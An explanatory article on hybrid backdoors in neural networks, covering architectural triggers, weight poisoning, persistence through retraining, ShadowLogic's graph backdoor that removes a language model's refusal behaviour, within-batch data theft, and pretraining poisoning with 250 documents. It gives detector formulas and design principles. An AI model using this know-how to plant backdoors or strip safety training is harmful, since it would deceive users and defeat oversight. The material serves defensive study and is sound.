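# Hybrid backdoors in neural networks: detecting and removing attacks planted in both architecture and training

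## What a backdoor is and where in a model's life it can be planted

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a signal the attacker chose. Without the signal, the network gives the answers its user expects, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through layers of arithmetic, and most of the numbers in that arithmetic come from training on examples. Most published attacks hide the behaviour either in what the network learned or in how its designer wired it. A hybrid backdoor uses both. Each of the usual remedies acts on only one of them, so a defender who applies a single remedy may leave a working backdoor behind.

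### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first backdoored image classifiers. One sorted US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. To plant the backdoor, the researchers copied stop-sign images from the training set, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They then trained the network on the ordinary and altered images together, without changing its architecture.

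The yellow square is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. The payload is what the backdoor does once active, in this case forcing the label "speed limit". Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% across the three classes, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants, which was 90.3% for stop signs with a sticker. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

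A buyer who tests this network on held-back images can measure only clean accuracy, because they don't know the trigger. The loss of 0.7 points looks like ordinary variation between training runs. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose, but a buyer without a cleanly trained version of the network for comparison would have little reason to suspect anything. The payload can also be a random wrong label instead of a chosen one. In another version of the attack, the network mislabeled stickered signs of any class this way, and its accuracy on such images dropped to 1.3%.

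### Architecture, weights and the exported file

Gu and colleagues write the work of a single layer as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that training adjusts, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The adjustable numbers are the weights. The architecture is everything else: how many layers there are, which function each applies, and which output feeds which input. Training a network again from scratch replaces every weight and keeps the architecture as it was.

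An attacker can plant a backdoor in either the weights or the architecture. Gu and colleagues (2017) sketched a design in which a second, separate network watches for the trigger and a final layer substitutes the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. They set it aside because, in their scenario, the user dictates the architecture, so they had to train the same behaviour into the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a trigger detector into the architecture itself, and it kept working after an honest user had retrained all the weights.

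Engineers often represent an architecture as a computational graph, a diagram of operations and the data that flows between them. In ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for moving models between software frameworks, the graph of a linear regression, $y = xa + c$, has two nodes, one that multiplies the input $x$ by the coefficients $a$ and one that adds the constant $c$. The graph also stores the learned values $a$ and $c$ as constants, called initializers. An image classifier has many more nodes and constants, but its file has the same form.

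An ONNX file can store a model's graph and weights together, so anyone able to rewrite the file can change either. The graph may also contain an "If" operator, which runs one of two smaller graphs depending on a condition. ONNX's developers recommend avoiding these branches where possible because they are usually slow and complex. An unexpected branch is therefore worth investigating, although it isn't proof of a backdoor.

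### Six stages, and what an attacker could change at each

A model's life begins with the choice of an architecture. A developer writes the model code, copies it from another project or lets an automated search propose a design. An attacker with access at this point could add operations that detect a trigger. These additions are easy to miss in copied code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that even standard networks such as ResNet circulate in several versions with subtle differences, which they believe to be innocent so far.

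The next stage is data collection, when an attacker could add or relabel examples so that the network learns to respond to the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to break into a system to do this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes how large public datasets are sometimes stored in pieces across many web domains, some of which expire. An attacker who buys an expired domain can serve altered content to every developer who still downloads from it.

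During training, an attacker could change the training code, swap the incoming data, or overwrite the resulting weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists control of source code and control of data as separate attacker capabilities. Control of source code extends to third-party libraries and the random number generator.

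Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a trained model to a new task. An attacker could poison the smaller dataset used for this round, or supply a starting model that already contains a backdoor.

Exporting a trained model saves it to a file in a format such as ONNX, and compiling translates it into code for a particular processor. An attacker who controls the converter or the compiler could insert new operations after all training and testing have finished. The attack in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) is designed to be harder to detect. The model classifies triggered inputs correctly before compilation and gives the attacker's label only afterwards, so even a tester who knew the trigger would find nothing wrong with the original model.

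Once a model is deployed, an attacker could still alter the stored file, the weights in memory or the hardware. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) includes attacks that flip individual bits of a model's weights. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the backdoor between minimal edits to the weights and logic in the hardware. Whenever the backdoor was planted, someone also has to present the trigger to the deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at test time.

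An attacker with access to the architecture or the export step can write a backdoor into the model's computation graph, and one with access to the data, training or fine-tuning can shape the weights. Deployment can expose either the graph or the weights to tampering.

### The hybrid backdoor

A hybrid backdoor has an architectural part in the computational graph and a learned part in the weights. The attacker may have planted the learned part by poisoning the training data, altering the training process or editing the weights directly.

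The clearest statement of the threat is a short section on "hybrid and combined modes" in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a July 2025 survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp of the Alan Turing Institute in London. In their example, an attacker runs a design found by automated search through a tampered compiler, which adds a hidden branch, and also mildly poisons the training data. They argue that combining the two kinds of attack allows one component to survive when a defender has dealt with the other. They conclude that protection has to cover the model's whole life, since a defence that watches a single insertion point will miss the others.

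Their table of attack types contains three hybrid rows.

| Row | What the attacker combines | Access the attacker needs | Why detection is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | A structural backdoor and malicious compilation | Model design and compiler | Removing one layer of the backdoor may leave another |
| D2 | A structural or hardware backdoor and mild data poisoning | Architecture and training data | A check of only the data or only the structure can miss the combined effect |
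| D3 | Malicious design, data poisoning and changes at compilation | Every stage of the life cycle | Each piece looks harmless by itself |

Childress and colleagues use "hybrid" more broadly than we defined it above. Row D1 describes a backdoor that combines two changes to the graph and has no learned part, so a thorough comparison of graphs could in principle expose all of it. Rows D2 and D3 describe hybrids that fit our definition.

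The survey argues for this threat but does not test it. It includes no experiment that builds a model with both parts, removes one and measures what remains. The references in its table do not provide that evidence either. For D2, the survey cites work on manipulated architecture search, an attack that it says elsewhere requires no explicit tampering with training data. For D3, it cites Bober-Irizar and colleagues, whose backdoor lies in the architecture alone. The survey also says that recent scans of public model files confirm a hybrid route, but those scans concern clean designs that picked up dormant branches during export, which again changes only the graph. Another passage classes the same findings as suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches.

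The reasoning behind the claim is still correct, but incomplete. Retraining changes a model's weights but not its graph, and cutting a branch out of the graph doesn't change the remaining weights. Whether the surviving part can still do harm depends on how the attacker joined the backdoor's two parts. In a redundant hybrid either part is enough, while in a split hybrid both are needed.

### Who could reach both parts

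No one has publicly documented a hybrid backdoor in use, and there is little evidence about simpler ones. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that most disclosed cases of model poisoning were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. Any ranking of likely attackers is therefore based on who has the necessary access rather than on past incidents.

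*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes what an attacker can access in three common arrangements. Someone who supplies only a dataset controls only the data. A cloud platform that trains a model for a customer controls the data and the training procedure, but cannot change the model's structure without the customer noticing. A party that supplies a finished model controls everything except the software the customer runs around it.

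By this reasoning, the supplier of pretrained models is the most plausible source of a hybrid backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) studies models that handle images and text together, and describes suppliers who ship weights, architecture definitions and exported graphs as one package. An attacker in that one position can change both the architecture and the weights, as the paper's own attack does. The attack adds a gate to the architecture that opens when a trigger word appears, and saves among the weights a list of numbers that the gate adds to the model's internal state.

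An intruder in an honest supplier's systems can plant the same backdoors as a dishonest supplier. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security firm Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing platform, that gave them access to public and private models. Checksums give little protection here. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, states that a checksum verifies a dataset's integrity only against the source and does not cover changes made before publication. The guidance recommends the same kind of check for models, where it has the same limit.

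Briglia and colleagues argue that poisoning the training of a large modern model is often impractical because it requires control over enormous computing resources. This is an obstacle for an outsider who wants to plant the learned part of a hybrid backdoor, but much less of one for a supplier, who trains the model anyway and could also fine-tune it or edit the weights directly afterwards.

How much of the supplier's hybrid backdoor survives depends on how the user uses the model. Bober-Irizar and colleagues distinguish three cases. A user who runs the model as delivered receives both parts intact. One who fine-tunes it keeps the architecture but changes the weights, which may weaken the learned part. One who takes only the architecture and retrains from scratch discards the learned part along with the supplier's weights, unless the new training data are also poisoned.

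The literature disagrees about whether an outsourced trainer can tamper with a model's architecture as well as its weights. Gu and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, assume that the customer fixes the architecture, which would limit a malicious trainer to the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues count outsourced training among the ways an attacker can deliver both. The disagreement probably comes down to what the customer loads. If the trainer returns only weights and the customer loads them into a trusted copy of the model code, the trainer can't change the architecture, but a customer who runs whatever file comes back doesn't have that protection.

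An insider may have legitimate access to both the model code and the training systems, particularly in a small team. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Little is known about the incident, and nothing in their account suggests a backdoor, but it indicates that even junior staff can have enough access to interfere with training. A hybrid backdoor is harder for one person to build when an organisation assigns design, training and release to different people.

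The least plausible route is two separate compromises, such as a poisoned public dataset and a tampered file converter. The same attacker would have to succeed twice, and the victim would have to use both on the same model. A split hybrid is harder still, because the part in the graph has to fit weights that the attacker may never have seen. Two unrelated attackers could also each leave a backdoor in the same model without coordinating. These would be separate backdoors with their own triggers rather than a hybrid, but the defender would still have to clean both the graph and the weights.

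## Backdoors in the architecture and why retraining leaves them in place

An architectural backdoor has three parts. A trigger detector computes a number from the input. This number is large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise. A signal path carries the number forward through the computational graph. At the re-entry point, an operation mixes the number into the network's ordinary calculation and changes the answer. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* that every successful architectural backdoor needs all three. They add that the detector must read data whose meaning the attacker can predict without knowing the weights, such as the raw image or the output of a frozen layer, whose weights the user leaves unchanged.

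An attacker can build all three parts from fixed operations such as averaging, subtraction and taking a maximum. Retraining leaves these operations unchanged but changes the weights around them, so whether a backdoor persists depends on whether retraining can adjust those weights to counteract it.

### The checkerboard detector

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain their design using AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet has convolutional layers, which extract visual features from the image, and fully connected layers, which turn those features into a label. A pooling layer between them shrinks a grid of numbers by replacing each region with a single value, such as its average. The researchers connected the input image to this pooling layer, applied a trigger detector to the image there, and added the result to the layer's normal output. The detector's signal bypasses the convolutional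 layers and enters the network just before the fully connected layers.

Their first detector responded to a 3×3 block of white pixels, which meant that an innocent white patch could also set it off. Their second responds to a 3×3 checkerboard:

$$A = \mathrm{avgpool}(e^{\beta \cdot img} - \delta)^{\alpha} \times \mathrm{avgpool}(e^{-\beta \cdot img} - \delta)^{\alpha}$$

Here $img$ is the image, with pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are constants that training cannot change. The operation avgpool averages each 3×3 neighbourhood. The printed formula is ambiguous about whether the power $\alpha$ is applied before or after the averaging, but the averaging comes last in the paper's step-by-step description.

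The exponential grows quickly as a pixel gets lighter, and the power exaggerates the difference. A white pixel therefore gets a high score, $h$, in the left-hand factor, and a black pixel gets a very low one, $l$. The right-hand factor reverses the sign of the image, so black pixels score $h$ and white pixels score $l$. An all-white patch averages $h$ on the left and $l$ on the right, so the product is $hl$. An all-black patch gives the same product. A checkerboard with five white and four black pixels averages roughly $5h/9$ on the left and $4h/9$ on the right, so the product is about $h^2/4$, which is far larger than $hl$ because $h$ is far larger than $l$. Both factors can be large only when a patch contains both light and dark pixels.

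The averages don't depend on how the pixels are arranged within the patch, so a hard edge between pure white and pure black would score about as high as a checkerboard. Weaker contrasts would produce smaller signals. Langford and colleagues point out that a network trained with this detector learns to account for the detector's "average leakage", the small signal it produces on ordinary images.

### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

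Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested their backdoor when the network was used directly, fine-tuned, and retrained from scratch. They compared it with BadNets-style data poisoning and with an attack that edits a trained network's weights by hand. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, so they measured triggered accuracy, the network's accuracy on images that contain the trigger. Lower triggered accuracy means a more successful attack.

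For direct use they chose CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing would score 10%.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models and reported the best in the table rather than a typical one, since an attacker who controls training could also choose the best. If the user never changes the weights, the architectural backdoor is no more dangerous than BadNets, and it reduces clean accuracy slightly more.

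In the fine-tuning experiment, the attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs, trained on 19,829 images, and the user fine-tuned it on 3,158 images of Belgian signs. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The BadNets backdoor faded more slowly. The architectural backdoor still worked after 20 epochs, although accuracy on images containing the trigger occasionally jumped because the network switched from one fixed wrong answer to another.

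To test retraining from scratch, the researchers discarded all the weights of a VGG-11 network, another standard image classifier, and trained it to recognise the faces of twelve celebrities. They repeated this 50 times. After retraining, networks that had carried a BadNets or hand-edited backdoor were no more sensitive to the trigger than an unattacked network. In networks with the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. Accuracy on clean images also fell modestly. Retraining on CIFAR-10 and on the German signs gave the same pattern.

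In the paper's examples, the retrained network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen that label, because the original network had no such class. The detector's signal is so large that it overwhelms the features of the face, and the new weights determine the label.

### How training can cancel a detector

Bober-Irizar and colleagues concluded from these experiments that an architectural backdoor needs a direct path from the input through the detector to the output, a detector that works whatever the weights are, and, if the attacker wants the model to output a particular label, some asymmetry between the output classes.

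The direct path matters because retraining changes the network's internal features. Even training the same architecture twice on the same data can produce the convolutional filters in a different order, so a detector attached to an intermediate layer would receive different numbers each time. The detector also cannot contain trainable weights, because retraining would overwrite them.

A targeted attack needs asymmetry in the architecture because a fully connected output layer connects every class to the previous layer in the same way. Only the weights distinguish "cat" from "dog", so an attacker who cannot predict the weights cannot aim for one class through such a layer. In their 2022 preprint, Bober-Irizar and colleagues called targeted attacks impossible with their design. For the published version, they added the signal to a single output instead, and the network gave the attacker's label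 on 100% of triggered images after retraining from scratch, whichever class they picked. This change made the output layer look odd, so a reviewer would notice it more easily.

The main weakness of this design is that the detector can fire by accident during training. If an ordinary training image contains something close to the trigger, the detector's signal pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the trainable weights to reduce the error. If this happens often enough, the weights can learn to compute the same signal and subtract it, so the detector remains in the architecture but no longer affects the answer. The researchers therefore replaced the white-block detector with the checkerboard one. They also observed that accidental firings are more likely with small triggers.

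In one experiment, researchers modified DARTS, a method that searches for good network designs, to favour designs whose performance dropped when the trigger was present. On handwritten digits, it found architectures that were slightly sensitive to the trigger, but not enough to change many predictions. During fine-tuning, the networks unlearned even this sensitivity within a few epochs. The sensitivity survived only when the trigger was outside the normal range of the data, such as negative pixel values in a dataset where all pixels are positive. Ordinary training images never contain such values, so they never activated the backdoor by accident, and training had no resulting errors to correct.

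Bober-Irizar and colleagues blame the weak results on the narrow range of designs that DARTS can express. They may be right, since Langford and colleagues cite later work by others that did find architectural backdoors by automated search. The failure is better evidence of how training cancels a weak detector than of the limits of automated search.

### A construction that holds for every set of weights

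Langford and colleagues set out to build a backdoor that training cannot cancel. They start with a detector $d$ that outputs a known value $v$ whenever the trigger is present, and sharpen it:

$$d^*(x) = (1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(d(x) - v))^{\alpha} \times (1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - d(x)))^{\alpha}$$

ReLU is a standard operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When $d(x)$ equals $v$, both ReLU terms are zero, both factors are 1, and $d^*(x) = 1$. When $d(x)$ differs slightly from $v$, one factor drops below 1, and raising it to a large power brings it close to zero. So $d^*(x)$ is 1 for the trigger and approximately 0 for nearly every other input.

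The backdoored network $f^*$ multiplies the output of the ordinary network $f$ by the reverse of that switch:

$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,(1 - d^*(x))$$

On an input without the trigger, $d^*(x) = 0$, so $f^*(x) = f(x)$ and the network behaves normally. On an input with the trigger, $d^*(x) = 1$, so $f(x)$ is multiplied by zero and every output is zero. Retraining cannot change this, because the trainable weights affect only $f(x)$, not $d^*(x)$.

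The same multiplication also prevents the network from learning anything from triggered examples. Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how much the error $\mathcal{L}$ would change if that weight changed slightly. For the weights $\theta$ of the ordinary network, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f^*}\,(1 - d^*(x))\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

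When the trigger is present, the middle factor is zero, so the whole product is zero. Even if the network's answer is badly wrong, the error produces no update to the weights. A defender who discovered the trigger would therefore achieve nothing by training the network on thousands of correctly labelled images stamped with it, though this would be a sensible remedy for a learned backdoor.

The checkerboard backdoor lacks this protection because it adds its signal instead of multiplying by zero. Gradients pass through addition, so each time the backdoor fires by accident, retraining can adjust the surrounding weights to compensate.

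The proof assumes that the detector receives the input in the form the attacker expects, and Langford and colleagues propose wrapping a suspect model in trainable layers that distort the trigger. The proof also covers only weights that come before the multiplication. Trainable layers after it still receive gradients and can learn to turn the zeros into a different label, but they can't recover the original image because the zeros are the same for every triggered input. Finally, the proof doesn't cover editing the graph, which remains the direct way to remove the backdoor.

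Bober-Irizar and colleagues designed their formula by hand for one pattern. Langford and colleagues built logic gates from ordinary network operations to detect arbitrary triggers. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and enough NAND gates together can carry out any logical test. They made one from addition, subtraction and the sign function, with no trainable weights. A random search over combinations of four operations found 1,067 exact versions of the gate, so the attack does not depend on any particular operation.

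### Twelve types of architectural backdoor

Langford and colleagues sort architectural backdoors into twelve types, based on three choices. The detector can rely on operators alone or on constants stored in the graph. The signal can travel by a separate, shared or interleaved path. The payload can be targeted, forcing a result the attacker chose, or untargeted, making the model fail.

The path has the greatest effect on how much the attacker has to add. The researchers built all twelve types into ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, and trained the resulting networks on CIFAR-10.

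| Path | How the signal travels | Added running time | Added lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Bypasses the ordinary layers | 4.3–6.0% | 6–9 |
| Shared | Passes through the ordinary layers, mixed with the data | 3.5–4.5%, except for one type at 11,380% | 6–8 if untargeted, over 100 if targeted |
| Interleaved | Leaves and rejoins the ordinary layers several times | 6.2–8.0% | 15–22 |

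All twelve backdoor types had an attack success rate of 100% and did not reduce clean accuracy. One, a targeted backdoor on a shared path with an operator-based detector, would make the network more than a hundred times slower, so it is hardly a practical threat. Most of the others take fewer than ten lines of code to implement.

To find out whether the backdoors left any trace in the weights, the researchers trained backdoored and clean networks from the same random starting point, with every source of randomness fixed. The finished weights were identical bit for bit. If no training image contains the trigger, the detector outputs zero throughout training, so the two networks perform the same calculation at every step. Even a perfect method of examining the weights would therefore miss the backdoor.

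The result depends on a perfect detector. When the detector gave small non-zero values on ordinary inputs, which Langford and colleagues call faint detections, the backdoored network ended up with different weights from the clean one. Its accuracy was still within about 2% of the clean network's. They conclude that a user would be unlikely to notice unless they already had a trained copy of the same model to compare.

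An attacker can also add a backdoor after training, because a detector that stays at zero on ordinary inputs works with any existing weights. The researchers inserted nine versions, with varying amounts of error, into a trained ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 92.96%. Accuracy hardly changed with eight of them and fell to 90.76% with the ninth, a shared-path backdoor with the largest error. The original checkerboard backdoor's leakage damaged accuracy unless the network had trained with the detector in place.

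### A trigger too faint to see

The triggers so far have been visible patterns. *A Backdoor Attack Scheme with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) hides the trigger in changes across the whole image that are too small for a person to see. The attack alters each pixel by at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, so that almost all the values are even after the model scales and rounds them. The detector counts the even values and, if the count passes a threshold, adds a large number to the output of a late pooling layer.

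The researchers added this detector to a ResNet-18 that was already trained. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 81% without triggers. When they put triggers on all the test images in one, two, three, four and five classes, accuracy fell to 73%, 64%, 56%, 49% and 41% respectively. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying every image in one class would lower accuracy by about 8 points. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points with each added class, which suggests that the model misclassified nearly every image with a trigger.

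Ma and colleagues also tried to teach the same trigger to an unmodified network by poisoning its training data, but the attack succeeded less often as training went on. An attacker would therefore have trouble getting both parts of a hybrid to respond to this trigger, at least with ordinary poisoning. The trigger may also fail outside the laboratory. Although the design is meant to cope with preprocessing, the pattern depends on exact pixel values, which resizing or recompressing an image would probably change.

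### From image classifiers to language models

The security company HiddenLayer coined the name ShadowLogic for backdoors that an attacker writes directly into a model's exported graph, with no retraining. Its researchers first demonstrated three. In a ResNet classifier, a patch of pure red pixels made the model label any image "tench", a kind of fish. In YOLO, which locates objects in video, a person and a cup in the same scene made the model stop reporting the person. In Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, a trigger word made the model print a sentence the researchers had chosen.

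Unlike the detectors in the other examples, the one in the YOLO example reads the network's own classifications instead of the raw image, so it works only while the network can recognise people and cups and reports them in the same positions. Fine-tuning for the same task would probably leave it working, but retraining on a different set of objects would disable it.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used the technique to bypass a language model's safety training. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a direction associated with refusing requests. They stored this direction in the graph as a constant, together with logic that uses it to shift the model's activations whenever a trigger phrase appears in the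 prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, attack success rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and to 70% for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model. The backdoor increased response time by about 1.2%.

A related attack exploits the way servers process several users' requests in batches. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues added operations to a language model's graph that copy data between users in the same batch (*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, 2025). An attacker who sends the trigger can receive another user's answer or replace it. Copying works every time the trigger fires, because it only redirects memory. The researchers also built a version that steers the victim's answer by changing the model's internal calculations. It could make a model repeat the victim's question, for example, and in the best configurations succeeded on 93% to 100% of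 samples across three models.

Neither paper tested whether its backdoor survives later training, and the proof by Langford and colleagues doesn't settle the question. Schulz and colleagues' trigger check compares the input with fixed words, so training can't affect it. Their payload, however, is a direction measured in one set of weights. Retraining from scratch would give the model new internal features, and the stored direction would probably lose its meaning. Light fine-tuning might well leave it effective. In Küchler and colleagues' attack, the trigger check also depends on the weights. It adds up some of the model's first-layer activations and compares the total with a stored number, which the attacker obtains by running the trigger through the model once. Fine-tuning that changed the first layer could shift the total so that it no longer matches.

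These backdoors are built into the graph, but parts of them are tuned to one set of weights and may not survive retraining. A backdoor is certain to survive only if its detector, path and payload are all independent of the weights that the user trains.

### A vendor's test of fine-tuning

Schulz and colleagues say they did not test fine-tuning. They consider persistence plausible and cite *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), which reports an experiment on a small image classifier. HiddenLayer ran that experiment, and the article ends by recommending the company's model scanner.

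Ring and Divyanshu used a classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a person. They gave one copy a graph backdoor that changes the answer to "no person" when a red square appears in the corner. They trained the same behaviour into another copy by fine-tuning it on data in which 30% of the images of people carried the red square and the label "no person". They then fine-tuned both copies on clean data.

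| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Learned backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Learned backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The first row shows that fine-tuning removed the effect of the learned backdoor. Afterwards, the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer on 35.68% of images with the red square, slightly less than the 36.16% for the original model, which has no backdoor and gives that answer only by mistake. The article understates this result when it says that fine-tuning more than halved the effect and that longer training would weaken it further.

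The result for the graph backdoor is convincing but unsurprising. Its detector compares raw pixels with fixed values, and its payload replaces the final output with fixed numbers, so no trainable weight could interfere with either. Ring and Divyanshu also converted the model from PyTorch, a framework for training models, to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast processing, and the backdoor worked in all three.

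The comparison is less informative about learned backdoors because the one tested was weak from the start. It failed on about a quarter of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points, which a buyer might have noticed. BadNets on CIFAR-10 did far better on both measures. A short fine-tuning run erased the weak backdoor in one small network, but it might not erase a strong one.

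### Checking the survey's figures

Childress and colleagues cite stronger evidence of persistence than the original papers contain. In their survey, they credit Langford and colleagues with a controlled study on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset of more than a million photographs. They report that an architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% attack success rate after the researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean data, while a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. Langford and colleagues' preprint of February 2024 contains neither figure, in its main text or appendices, and describes no retraining on ImageNet. Its training experiments use CIFAR-10, and the success rate it reports is 100%. Langford and colleagues published the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, and it is worth checking that version for the 96.2% before quoting it.

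The survey also states that ShadowLogic persisted after full retraining on ImageNet. HiddenLayer's original article claims that such backdoors survive fine-tuning, but reports no test of either fine-tuning or retraining. Ring and Divyanshu published their experiment a month after the survey, and it tested only fine-tuning, on a much smaller dataset.

The survey's table of attack types needs a similar correction. Childress and colleagues describe its twelve categories, including the three hybrid rows, as adapted from Langford and colleagues. Langford and colleagues also list twelve types, but they sort backdoors by how they work inside the graph, and none of their types involves a compiler, poisoned data or a combination of attacks. The hybrid categories are the survey's own, and the 100% success rates that Langford and colleagues measured do not apply to them.

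Two results support the claim that architectural backdoors survive retraining, and neither depends on the doubtful figures. Bober-Irizar and colleagues repeatedly retrained small image classifiers, and the backdoors survived. There is also a proof that applies to a network of any size, provided that the backdoor has the form the proof assumes. The published backdoors for language models do not fully have that form, so it is still a prediction that they would survive retraining.

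## Backdoors learned in training and how they outlast later training

Any further training can alter the learned part of a hybrid backdoor, and no proof like the one by Langford and colleagues shows that it will survive. But some learned backdoors survive several rounds of clean training, and researchers have built others that do nothing until the user fine-tunes, compresses or compiles the model.

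### The poisoning objective

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Poisoned data add a second term to that loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x \oplus t),\,y^*)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for the input $x$, $\ell$ is the error on one example, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first term measures error on ordinary examples with their correct labels $y$. The second measures error on examples that carry the trigger $t$ and the attacker's label $y^*$. Their balance depends on $\rho$, the poisoned share of the data. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign attack, the first term falls when the network labels a plain stop sign "stop", and the second falls when it labels a stickered one "speed limit".

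A network can reduce both terms at once because ordinary images never contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the attacker's rule. The rule is also easy to learn because the poisoned examples all push the weights in a similar direction. Stop signs vary in angle, lighting and background, but the trigger looks much the same every time and always comes with the same label. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on a weighted sum of these two terms, plus two more that kept it close to the original model. Attack success passed 90% while clean accuracy was still near 20%.

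### Other routes into the weights

An attacker who can edit the training code can plant a backdoor without changing the dataset. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) describes an earlier attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that adds the backdoor objective to the loss function. Inspecting the stored dataset would not reveal this attack.

Training updates the weights after each small batch, so the result also depends on the order of the data. An attacker who controls only the shuffling could in principle group clean examples into a batch whose update resembles that of a poisoned one.

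Hong and colleagues edit the weights of a finished model without training it. They look for neurons they can switch off with hardly any change in accuracy. They raise the weights around these neurons until they respond strongly to the trigger and weakly to everything else, and then connect them to the attacker's label. The method needs a small sample of similar images rather than the original training set. Across four datasets, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

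An optional step protects the edited weights from fine-tuning. Take a neuron with output $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$. The gradient for its incoming weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,w \cdot x + b > 0\,]\cdot x$$

The middle factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. Hong and colleagues set the constant $b$, which they call a guard bias, so that ordinary inputs leave the neuron at or near zero. Clean examples then produce almost no gradient, so fine-tuning on them barely changes $w$, and an unsuspecting user has no other examples. In Langford and colleagues' architectural backdoor, triggered examples produce no gradient. The guard bias protects the backdoor only while the neuron stays inactive on the user's data, and a new task may activate it. The hand-edited backdoor that Bober-Irizar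 and colleagues tested did not survive fine-tuning.

### How little poison a language model needs

Language models first learn from vast amounts of public web text, which anyone can publish, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

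Researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

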